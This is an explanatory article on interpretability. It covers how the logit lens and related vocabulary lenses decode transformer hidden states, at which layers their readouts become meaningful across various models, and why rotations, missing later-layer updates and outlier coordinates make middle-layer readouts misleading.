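# Where vocabulary-projection lenses stop working in the middle of transformers

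## How a hidden state is turned into a list of words

A vocabulary lens is a tool for looking at what a language model has computed partway through choosing its next word. Language models such as GPT-2, Claude and DeepSeek are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text layer by layer to compute a probability for every possible next word. Between the first and last layers, the model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A vocabulary lens converts one of these lists into a ranking of words. Interpretability researchers use the rankings to study how a model arrives at an answer, and safety auditors use them to look for things a model has computed that do not appear in its output.

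The oldest such tool, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It needs no training because it reuses the model's own final step. It usually returns sensible words near the end of a network, but in the middle it often returns noise, filler or the word the model has just read, even though those layers are doing computation.

### One token's path through a transformer

Models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while most of the recent open models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* have between 115,000 and 250,000.

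Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and follow its last token, "in". The model looks the token up in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets back a vector, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. The layers then change this vector, 48 of them in the same model. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and only through attention can anything about the Eiffel Tower reach the position of "in". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on that one position alone, and often supplies stored facts. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

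h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, the vector at this position after layer ℓ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expands the recursion to show that the hidden state after any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The sum does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer adds something that cancels it.

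After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, or logit, which is computed by multiplying each number in the token's row by the matching number in the normalized vector and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a good model should put most of the probability on "Paris" and some on "the".

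Elhage and colleagues warn against reading the unembedding matrix as the inverse of the embedding, despite its name. They imagine a transformer with no layers, in which a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding matrix. The best this model could do is predict which tokens usually follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so the two matrices together should encode what comes next rather than a copy of the input. GPT-2, however, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and an unmodified embedding there decodes to roughly the input token.

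### Applying the last step early

Adding one vector to another does not change its length. The state after layer 10 therefore has exactly as many numbers as the state after layer 48, and the model's output step fits both. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives this shared size as the basis of the logit lens, which is nothing more than the output step applied too soon:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

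W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalization. Sorting the vocabulary by the resulting probabilities gives a readout, a ranked list of tokens for one hidden state.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what this amounts to. Since every layer only adds, the final state splits into two pieces at any depth:

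h_final = h_ℓ + (sum of the outputs of all layers after ℓ)

The model's real prediction is softmax(W_U norm(h_final)), where h_final is the hidden state at a given layer plus the updates that later layers add. The logit lens replaces those updates with zero, which is convenient but sometimes a poor approximation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the readout as the model's prediction at that layer, assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream. This is a strong assumption, because the later layers always run in ordinary use. Training also scores only the final output, so nothing directly requires middle states to be decodable with the unembedding matrix.

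Suppose a model's hidden states have two numbers, its vocabulary has three words, and normalization divides each vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared numbers). Partway through the network, the state at "in" is (1, 7). Its root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the normalized state is (0.2, 1.4). The row for "Paris" in the unembedding matrix is (2, 0), so "Paris" scores 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 1.4 = 0.4. "Rome", with the row (1, 1), scores 1.6, and "the", with the row (0, 2), scores 2.8.

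The softmax exponentiates the logits 0.4, 1.6 and 2.8 to get 1.49, 4.95 and 16.44, then divides each result by their sum, 22.89. The logit lens readout is therefore 6.5% for "Paris", 21.6% for "Rome" and 71.8% for "the".

The remaining layers together add (6, −8), so the final state is (7, −1). Its root mean square is again 5, and the same steps give the model's actual prediction.

| Word | Row of W_U | Score partway | Lens probability | Added by later layers | Final score | Final probability |
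|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 6.5% | +2.4 | 2.8 | 80.5% |
| Rome | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 21.6% | −0.4 | 1.2 | 16.2% |
| the | (0, 2) | 2.8 | 71.8% | −3.2 | −0.4 | 3.3% |

The scores add up exactly across the table only because the two states happen to have the same size. In a real model, the normalization factor differs from layer to layer, but the scores still add up if the factor is fixed at its final value. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as direct logit attribution, in which a researcher can calculate each layer's share of any word's score because the final scores are a linear function of the summed layer outputs.

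### Scoring a readout against the output

There are several ways to measure how wrong the lens was in the miniature model, and they can give quite different impressions of the same readout.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the lens and the model's final prediction rank the same token first. Here the lens puts "the" first and the model puts "Paris" first, so this position counts as a miss. Some work reports the reverse, the share of top tokens that later change. Other studies compare the readout with the correct answer instead of the model's own. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, for example, checks whether "7" ranks first in the readout for "2 + 5 =". A low score on this measure can mean either that the lens failed or that the model's own answer is wrong.

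A less strict measure is rank, the position of a chosen token in the sorted readout, where 1 is the best. In the example, "Paris" has rank 3, the worst possible rank in a three-word vocabulary. In GPT-2, rank 3 would be close to the top, with more than 50,000 tokens below it. Researchers can also track the rank of any token, including one that the model never outputs.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the two probability distributions as wholes. With p for the model's final distribution and q for the lens's,

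KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as the lens gives little probability to tokens that the model favours. In the example, "Paris" contributes 2.02, "Rome" −0.05 and "the" −0.10, for a total of 1.87 nats, or 2.70 bits if the logarithm is to base 2. Swap p and q and the answer is 2.12 nats. KL divergence is lopsided in this way, so it is not a distance, and a study has to state which direction it used.

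A percentage scale makes depth comparable across models, since layer 20 can be late in one and early in another. The first layer is at 0% and the last is at 100%.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in a LessWrong post, *interpreting GPT*. In the main example, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token for every position at every second layer. The middle layers were interpretable. From the first layer upwards, the tokens tended to go from nonsense, to shallow guesses of roughly the right part of speech or register, to better guesses, though some positions skipped a stage. The token distributions converged towards the final one and often came close to it long before the last layer.

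Most of the lens's wrong guesses at earlier layers were plausible. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens ranked "oreceptor" first for some layers, as in "autoreceptor", before the correct "oregressive" replaced it. After "model with 175", it ranked "million" first for some layers, and the model's final prediction was a comma, where the true text had "billion". Token ranks showed a similar pattern with less noise. In most cases, the model's final top token was already near the top by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first.

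nostalgebraist took this to suggest that the model forms a rough guess at the next token and then refines it. The post also gave two reasons why the readouts might make sense, even though a network could in principle use different coordinates at every layer and still produce the same output. First, each layer in a residual network adds to the existing vector, so leaving the vector unchanged is the easy default. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights that favors many small changes over one large one. Both push the network towards a shared set of coordinates and gradual change.

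Belrose and colleagues call the same idea iterative inference, in which each layer incrementally updates a latent prediction of the next token. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reapplied the logit lens to GPT-2 and again found that the right token often appears around the middle layers and that later layers mostly raise its probability.

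Some of the original evidence fits less well. In one test text, a sentence about people sometimes using "plasma" to mean a state of matter is followed by one that begins "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma" next, which it only needs to copy from the previous sentence, yet the lens ranks the word poorly until the very last layers. The information must have been in the network earlier, in a form the lens did not show. The post's first account of the input tokens also needed correcting. A KL plot seemed to show the input vanishing in one jump after the first layer, but a commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence does not measure distance along a path. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the jump was far smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, which is low but much better than chance.

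The top guess after the first layer mostly reflects which words are common in English, such as "the" and "of". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked the top token through the layers of four open models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early guesses.

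The guess may come from the lens rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, a variant that researchers train to match the model's final output, and a trained lens falls back on common words when a hidden state contains little useful information. Their better evidence for stages does not depend on a lens. They took Pythia's hidden state from a question about sentiment and pasted it, at the same layer, into a run on a multiple-choice question. Doing this at an early layer made little difference to the form of the answer, which was still A, B, C or D, but doing it at a later layer made the model answer "positive" or "negative". So the model does seem to determine the set of possible answers before it chooses among them, at least on short tasks with fixed options.

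The argument from addition is also weaker for some newer models that alter the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carries four parallel streams through its 43 layers and mixes them at every step with learned weights. Anyone applying a lens therefore has to choose which stream or combination to decode, and the later mixing remains even when the later outputs are set to zero. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the mixing matters by switching it off in one half of the network at a time. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 1.9% when they did this in the second half, but by 41% in the first. The plain sum is therefore a fair approximation for each stream late in this model and a bad one early on. Another design repeats layers. According to Raschka, GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice for each token,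 so "the state after layer 30" could mean either of two vectors.

### Three meanings of "readable"

Researchers use the word "readable" in at least three ways. The measures above mostly compare a readout with the model's output, so they fit the sense in which a readable state is one that predicts the output.

A state is readable, in the sense closest to the 2020 post, if the readout matches the token that the model eventually predicts. This is easy to test on millions of positions, because the readout only has to be compared with the model's own output.

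A state can also be readable because the readout names a concept the model is using, whether or not the model is about to say it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the next token is almost certainly "edly". Yet with the Jacobian lens, a later relative of the logit lens, "orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "edly" appeared only in the last few. Those middle layers would all count as failures under top-1 agreement, even though they are useful for finding out what else the model was representing.

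A readout alone can't establish the second meaning, that the model is "using" something, because a hidden state can contain information that the rest of the model never uses. The same problem affects probes, small classifiers that researchers train on labelled hidden states to detect one chosen property, such as the sentiment of a sentence. Barez and colleagues say in their survey that decoded tokens show at most what one can recover from a state, not what the model's computation relies on.

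The third meaning addresses that objection by requiring that the readout name a direction in the hidden state that changes the output when altered. Testing this takes an intervention, an experiment that edits the hidden state and runs the remaining layers on the edited version. In a simple case from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the position of "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Copying that whole state into the matching place in a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The state evidently carries the information needed to answer "Paris", but the experiment does not show that the part the lens reads as "France" caused the change, because the rest of the vector was copied too.

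Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". When they ran the prompt again and swapped only the direction for "Soccer" in the hidden state with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". Failed interventions are harder to interpret. An ablation removes a direction without replacing it, but Barez and colleagues point out that a model may keep a second copy of the same information or reach the answer by another route. An ablation that changes nothing therefore does not prove that the model was ignoring what the researcher removed.

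## At which layers the logit lens stops giving sensible words

In most of the models that researchers have measured, the logit lens produces little useful output until between halfway and four-fifths of the way through the network. The unreadable range often starts at the first layer. Failures in the middle layers matter more than those in the first few, because by the middle the model has computed more that a reader might want to see.

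### Where sensible words begin

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to 29 open models with 12 to 48 layers. They gave each model short family stories that end in an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and decoded the hidden state at the last token. At every layer they added up the probabilities of fourteen family words, including "daughter" and "uncle", whether or not the correct word was the most likely of them. In all the models, the total became very high at around two-thirds depth. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models reached that point latest and Microsoft's Phi-4 earliest, while in the Pythia models the total did not rise steadily. Models from the same series behaved alike, which suggests the training recipe has a large influence.

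The survey included four sizes of GPT-2, the model on which the lens is known for working well. They too settled on family words only at around two-thirds depth. GPT-2 seems unusual mainly before that point, where nostalgebraist's readouts were often already plausible guesses. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the plain logit lens beat the newer Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of the 23 tested in GPT-2 medium. The post judged the lenses at least partly by how well they predict tokens, which the Jacobian lens is not designed to do. Still, the result fits the idea that GPT-2's hidden states need little correction.

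The logit lens works much worse on GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI. A comment on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* describes the lens as basically useless there, with very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last and slightly better results in the larger versions. nostalgebraist tried to improve the lens by passing each hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it. Even with this variant, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. This finding is based on a single published example, which uses a passage from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

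Averaged over a lot of text, the lens's accuracy rises gradually across layers, without a sharp boundary. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often the lens ranks the true next token first in a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens. The share was 3.0% at layer 0, 10.8% at layer 6, 22.7% at layer 8 and 39.0% at layer 11. The layer 11 figure is the model's own accuracy, because the lens and the output step are identical there. At layer 6, just past the middle, the lens was therefore only about 28% as accurate as the model's final output.

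The lens does fail specifically in the middle layers in one setting, when a researcher decodes what a single unit adds to the running sum instead of the sum itself. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that these additions decoded to readable words at both ends of the network and to noise in the middle. Accuracy in the middle layers was 5 to 8%, compared with 30 to 36% after a learned linear correction. In one example, the model had to produce "worst" as the opposite of "best". The uncorrected lens showed the relevant computation only at layers 9 to 11, while the corrected lens first showed it six layers earlier.

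The probability of a single word can change much more abruptly than average accuracy. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracked a target word through a 28-layer model, with and without an instruction to avoid it. The word's probability stayed near zero from layer 0 to layer 21 in every condition. With the instruction, it then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when the model produced it. The paper interprets the flat stretch as the model not yet having selected a token, and places the effect of the instruction in layers 22 to 27. But the probability would also look flat if the instruction had already taken effect in layers the lens can't read, so the lens data alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

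Two models that accept speech gave very different results under the same criterion. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) counted a readout as correct if the model's final top token was among the lens's top three. Kimi-Audio scored zero until layer 19 and then climbed sharply at layer 21. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 40% in its middle layers and rose further from layer 21.

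In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the logit lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a multi-step prompt that leads through "Mars" to the answer "red". Below 58 on a layer scale from 0 to 100, the lens gave uninterpretable readouts such as "vah", "valea" and "general". Above that, it showed "Mars" and then "red". The paper reports 25 evenly spaced layers on this scale because Anthropic has not published the model's number of layers.

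*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have an unusual behaviour. In a 16-layer version of the open model OLMo, it measured how much probability the lens gave to words related to that behaviour. At layer 7, the signal was at or below the noise floor for all three families of model organism, except when the lens decoded the difference between the altered and original models' hidden states for the MilitarySubmarine family. Results were often substantially better at later layers.

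The studies in the table below use such different criteria that a gap of a few layers between two rows does not mean much. Some studies number layers from 0.

| Model | Layers | Where sensible readouts begin | Criterion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Often by the middle | Final top token already ranks near the top | nostalgebraist |
| 29 open models | 12–48 | About two-thirds depth | High total probability on family words | Curth and colleagues |
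| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 32 | Layer 21, with the last layer kept in the lens | Top tokens look interpretable in one passage | Belrose and colleagues |
| BLOOM-560M | 24 | Input token often first in more than half the layers | Top token is a plausible continuation | Belrose and colleagues |
| OPT-125M | 12 | Input token often first in more than half the layers | Top token is a plausible continuation | Belrose and colleagues |
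| 12-layer model | 12 | Layer 8 | Lens passes half of the model's own next-token accuracy | *Darkness Visible* |
| 28-layer model | 28 | Layer 22 | Target word rises above near-zero probability | *Semantic Gravity Wells* |
| OLMo model organisms | 16 | After layer 7, with one exception | Behaviour-related words exceed the noise floor | *The Model Organism Lottery* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not public | About 58% depth | Known intermediate words appear on one prompt | Gurnee and colleagues |

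### What the lens returns instead

Many failed readouts are noise, words with no apparent connection to the text. Gupta and colleagues ranked tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia and found that the logit lens's top guesses at early layers mostly fell outside the 1,000 most frequent. A token picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would also fall outside the top 1,000 about 98% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the model starts with rare words.

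The logit lens sometimes returns the input token, which is easier to mistake for a real finding than a nonsensical word is. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, and Meta's OPT-125M, the top token was often the one the model had just read. At many layers and positions in BLOOM-560M, the lens gave the input token a very high probability, so filtering out low-confidence readouts would not remove these cases. A reader who sees "Paris" at the position of "Paris" learns almost nothing about what the model is doing with the word. Comparing each readout with its input token is a simple way to catch this.

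Other readouts consist of filler, such as spaces, punctuation and formatting marks. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded a depth-recurrent transformer, a model that runs the same blocks of layers repeatedly. On the first pass, the first three blocks gave spaces, tabs and the number signs that mark headings, while the fourth gave unrelated words, including "heavier", "colleges" and "coloured". By the eighth pass, the first three blocks mostly gave digits, but the fourth still gave words like "weekend" and "classrooms". In this model, readability depends on both the block and how much computation has already happened, and running one more block can make a readout worse.

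Belrose and colleagues measured the lens's bias toward certain tokens. They averaged each token's probability over many positions, for both the lens and the model's final output. If the lens were uncertain but unbiased, the two averages would match. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, a model 75 times larger, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The lens must therefore favour some tokens at these layers regardless of the text.

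A lens that gives a plausible word other than the next token may not have failed, as with "orange" in the citrus experiment. The logit lens also picked up such words when Sonnet 4.5 copied out the same sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and later "seven", both steps in the calculation.

Sometimes the lens readout at an intermediate layer is more accurate than the model's final answer. On the longest family stories, Curth and colleagues found that the lens ranked the correct relation first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning. At the final layer, accuracy fell to 10%, and the top token was often a blank line of underscores. They suspect this happened because the prompt lacked the model's chat format. Scoring the lens by its agreement with the final output would therefore penalize correct readouts whenever the final output is wrong.

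### What moves the boundary

In the family stories, difficulty also affected where correct answers appeared in some models. The easiest stories need two steps. For example, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The hardest stories in the main test need ten steps. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for the easier stories than for the harder ones. Most smaller models showed no such gap, but they were also bad at the task.

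The depth at which a word becomes readable and the depth at which the information it depends on arrives are separate measurements, so a later readout does not have to mean that the information arrives later. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, then copied hidden states from the original run into the altered one to see when the original answer came back. In simple stories about siblings, information about the changed relation tended to reach the final token earlier when the story was longer. This did not hold for stories with more varied relations.

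The layer at which the logit lens gives a sensible word varies as much between individual words as between whole tasks. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" after "Abraham" already ranks first at layer 0. "Moon" overtakes "planet" at layer 10, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, ranks first only at the last layer, 11.

Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found a similar spread between types of word in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. For facts that take three tokens to write, the first token emerged at around layer 27 in Pythia, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. This makes sense for an answer like "New York City", since "York" is easy to guess once "New" is in place. Anyone checking whether a model has settled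 on a name should therefore expect to look deeper for its first token than for the later ones. The logit lens would probably need more layers than the tuned lens to show the same tokens.

The writing system can affect both what the lens shows and at which layers. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-13B to convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters, "ka", "adu" and "va", before the Devanagari output. These pieces have the right sound but would count as wrong if compared with the output token. Newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, split Devanagari characters into bytes, so the readout consists of fragments that mean nothing on their own. A broken readout in such a language may therefore reflect the tokenizer more than the hidden state.

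The logit lens can show almost nothing useful when the input isn't ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the sequence of a fluorescent protein and a face drawn with typed characters. For both inputs, the logit lens output was mostly noise until the final few layers, where it converged on the next token. The Jacobian lens produced a coherent series of concepts from the same hidden states, so the model had evidently recognized more than the logit lens showed.

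Fine-tuning can move the boundary within a single model. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories in two ways. Updating every weight made the family words readable much earlier, particularly in the larger models, but destroyed the models' general language ability. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additions to the existing weights, left the boundary at about the same depth when applied only to attention. A depth measured on a base model may therefore be wrong for a heavily retrained version.

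### Layer contrast fails on most models

These differences become a practical problem when a method relies on the lens. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, is an attempt to make models more truthful without retraining them. It assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually in the later layers, so a word whose probability rises a lot between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be true. At each step, DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers and chooses the one whose distribution differs most from the final distribution. It discards words that the final layer considers unlikely and scores each remaining word v by

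score(v) = log q_final(v) − log q_early(v),

where q_final and q_early are the probabilities at the two layers. A softmax then turns the scores back into probabilities.

Chuang and colleagues, who introduced DoLa in 2024, reported results only for the first generation of Llama. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and searched for the best settings for each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia-6.9B. It did not change for five of the other models and fell for three, most for Qwen2-72B, from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, a test of choosing the factual continuation of a news text, Llama 1 improved from 58% to 63% and Pythia fell from 51% to 48%. The other eight models changed by no more than one point.

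Even the original gain was smaller than first reported. On a TruthfulQA measure of how much weight a model gives to true answers, Llama 1's score was reported to rise from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that this calculation had left out the softmax, an omission that can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. With the softmax included, the score rose to 0.52.

Their explanation is that the early layers have little to contribute. In their plots of lens probabilities on TruthfulQA, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Suppose the final layer gives a false answer 30% and a true one 20%, while the early layer gives each 0.01%. DoLa subtracts the same amount from both log-probabilities, so the false answer stays ahead by a ratio of 3 to 2. The rule for choosing the early layer probably makes this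 worse, since the layer that differs most from the output is likely to be one where the lens doesn't work. But the plots show the same timing for Llama 1 and Pythia, which DoLa does help on this test, so timing alone cannot explain why DoLa works on some models and not on others.

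## Why the output vocabulary misreads earlier layers

Training fits the unembedding matrix only to the hidden state after the last layer. In an earlier state, the same coordinates may represent different things, and whatever the remaining layers would add is missing. These two problems have different symptoms and need different fixes.

### The same concept in different directions

A concept in a hidden state often corresponds to a direction, and moving the hidden state along that direction makes the concept stronger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the residual stream has no built-in coordinate system. Each layer can use whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to align with the unembedding matrix. The layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix the information before it reaches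 the output.

The three-word model from the first section shows how badly a rotation alone can mislead. Its state partway through was (1, 7), and the logit lens ranked "the" first with 71.8%. Suppose this layer stores everything a quarter turn away from the coordinates of the last layer. Turning a state (x, y) back takes one fixed matrix:

R(x, y) = (y, −x), so R(1, 7) = (7, −1)

This is exactly the model's final state, which decodes to "Paris" with 80.5%. All the information for the answer was already there at the earlier layer. With a different prompt, the lens can make the opposite mistake:

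| State partway | Top word in the logit lens | State after turning back | Top word then |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 7) | the, 71.8% | (7, −1) | Paris, 80.5% |
| (−1, −7) | Paris, 71.8% | (−7, 1) | the, 80.5% |

Both uncorrected readouts are confident and plausible, so a reader could not tell from them alone that they are wrong. The example also shows that layers can rotate the residual stream even though they only add to it. The later layers do this by adding a vector that depends on the state, here (6, −8) in the first case and (−6, 8) in the second.

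If a change of coordinates explains why the lens misreads a layer, a single matrix fitted to that layer on some texts should correct its readouts on other texts. The same matrix should also work fairly well on neighbouring layers and worse on distant ones.

Belrose and colleagues looked for this drift in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of its layers. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies from token to token and which coordinates vary together. For two such matrices A and B, the measure of similarity was

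similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The result is 1 when both matrices have the same pattern, whatever their scale. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the raw comparison. Without them, similarity fell smoothly as the number of layers between two states grew. The covariance at the last layer often differed sharply from that of the layers before it, which is bad for the logit lens because it decodes every state as if it came from there.

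Covariance is only indirect evidence of drift. It changes when layers add new information, even if the old information stays where it was, and a rotation leaves it unchanged if the states vary equally in every direction. A more direct test was to train a corrective map for each layer (the tuned lens) and try it on other layers. Each map usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger where the covariances were less alike (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78), as expected if the representation drifts gradually.

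Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B, one at a time. Perplexity barely rose except when they skipped the first layer, which did serious damage. Later layers could evidently still use a state that had missed one update, so no single layer after the first can change the format very much, and the mismatch with the output builds up over many layers.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least, the directions that represent vocabulary tokens probably do more than rotate together from layer to layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how similar the Jacobian lens's token directions are to one another at different layers. Rotating all the directions together would leave these similarities unchanged. The similarities instead divided the layers into three blocks, covering roughly the first third, a long middle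 stretch and a few layers at the end, so the directions must also move relative to one another between blocks. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the study sampled only some of the layers, and the early block could partly reflect a failure of the Jacobian lens at that depth.

### What later layers always add

Even if every layer used the same coordinates, an intermediate state would still be unfinished. The logit lens sets the remaining updates to zero, but their average over many texts need not be zero. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a network might come to rely on this average as a constant term:

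b_ℓ = average over texts of (sum of the outputs of all layers after ℓ)

Suppose the later layers of the three-word model add (3, 0) at every position, on top of anything that depends on the text. Before normalization, this raises the score of "Paris" by 6 and that of "Rome" by 3, and leaves "the" unchanged. A lens that omits the constant would give "Paris" too low a score on every prompt. Adding one fixed vector per layer would correct this without any rotation, and the tuned lens includes such a vector.

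This explanation predicts the same error on all texts. The strong bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B fits that prediction, but any fault that makes a lens return the same tokens everywhere would also produce this bias, so the measurement can't be used to determine how much of it comes from missing averages.

Bias also means that a curve rising from layer to layer does not necessarily show the model gradually becoming more confident in a word. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational forecaster's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, but anyone who knew which tokens the lens underrates could predict which ones would rise and make money by betting on them. A rise is evidence about a particular prompt only if it is larger than the usual rise for that word on unrelated text.

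In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the final layer of Pythia 410M that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons shift the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies, which the model defaults to when it is uncertain. Earlier states lack this adjustment, and because its size depends on the context, adding a constant vector can restore only its average.

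### A few very large coordinates

In many models, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, examined three Llama models and Qwen3 1.7B. They called a coordinate massive if its size exceeded five times the median in its state at any layer or token. Each model had only five to ten massive coordinates. The largest values ranged from 280 in the smallest Llama (135 million parameters) to 3,920 in the largest (2.56 billion).

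A single very large value can dominate the normalization step. If one number in a 4,096-number state is 2,000 and the rest are 1, the root mean square is about 31, so normalization turns the large number into about 64 and the others into about 0.03. If the unembedding matrix gives the large coordinate more than negligible weight, that coordinate determines the token ranking, and the same tokens rank first regardless of the text.

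If the matrix gives the coordinate almost no weight, the other scores keep their order because they are all divided by the same number, but they move closer together and the readout becomes nearly flat. GPT-2's normalization also adds a fixed vector after rescaling. When the rest of the state shrinks, that vector has more influence on the ranking, and it too favours the same tokens everywhere.

The large values persist because later layers keep adding to these coordinates while responding to them only weakly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this read-blindness, which slightly overstates the effect. The value projection, the matrix that selects what attention copies from a token, typically gave a massive coordinate about 28 to 43% of the average squared weight even at the layer where it was least sensitive to that coordinate. Still, almost every massive coordinate scored as less readable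 than almost every ordinary one.

Large values in the middle layers may be gone by the last layer. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) follows the first token through Meta's 40-layer Llama 2 13B. The MLP at layer 3 writes a very large vector at that token's position, and the vector stays until the last few layers replace it with the next-token prediction. A logit lens applied in between would decode a vector that the model's own output step never processes.

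The first token is a special case, and few people apply a lens to it. If one extreme value is enough to count a coordinate as massive, the count doesn't show how often that coordinate disturbs readouts at ordinary positions. A few extreme positions could also dominate the covariance in Pythia 12B. There is some evidence that outliers affect lenses more broadly. When Belrose and colleagues moved corrective maps between layers, maps trained on layers with the two outlier coordinates did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

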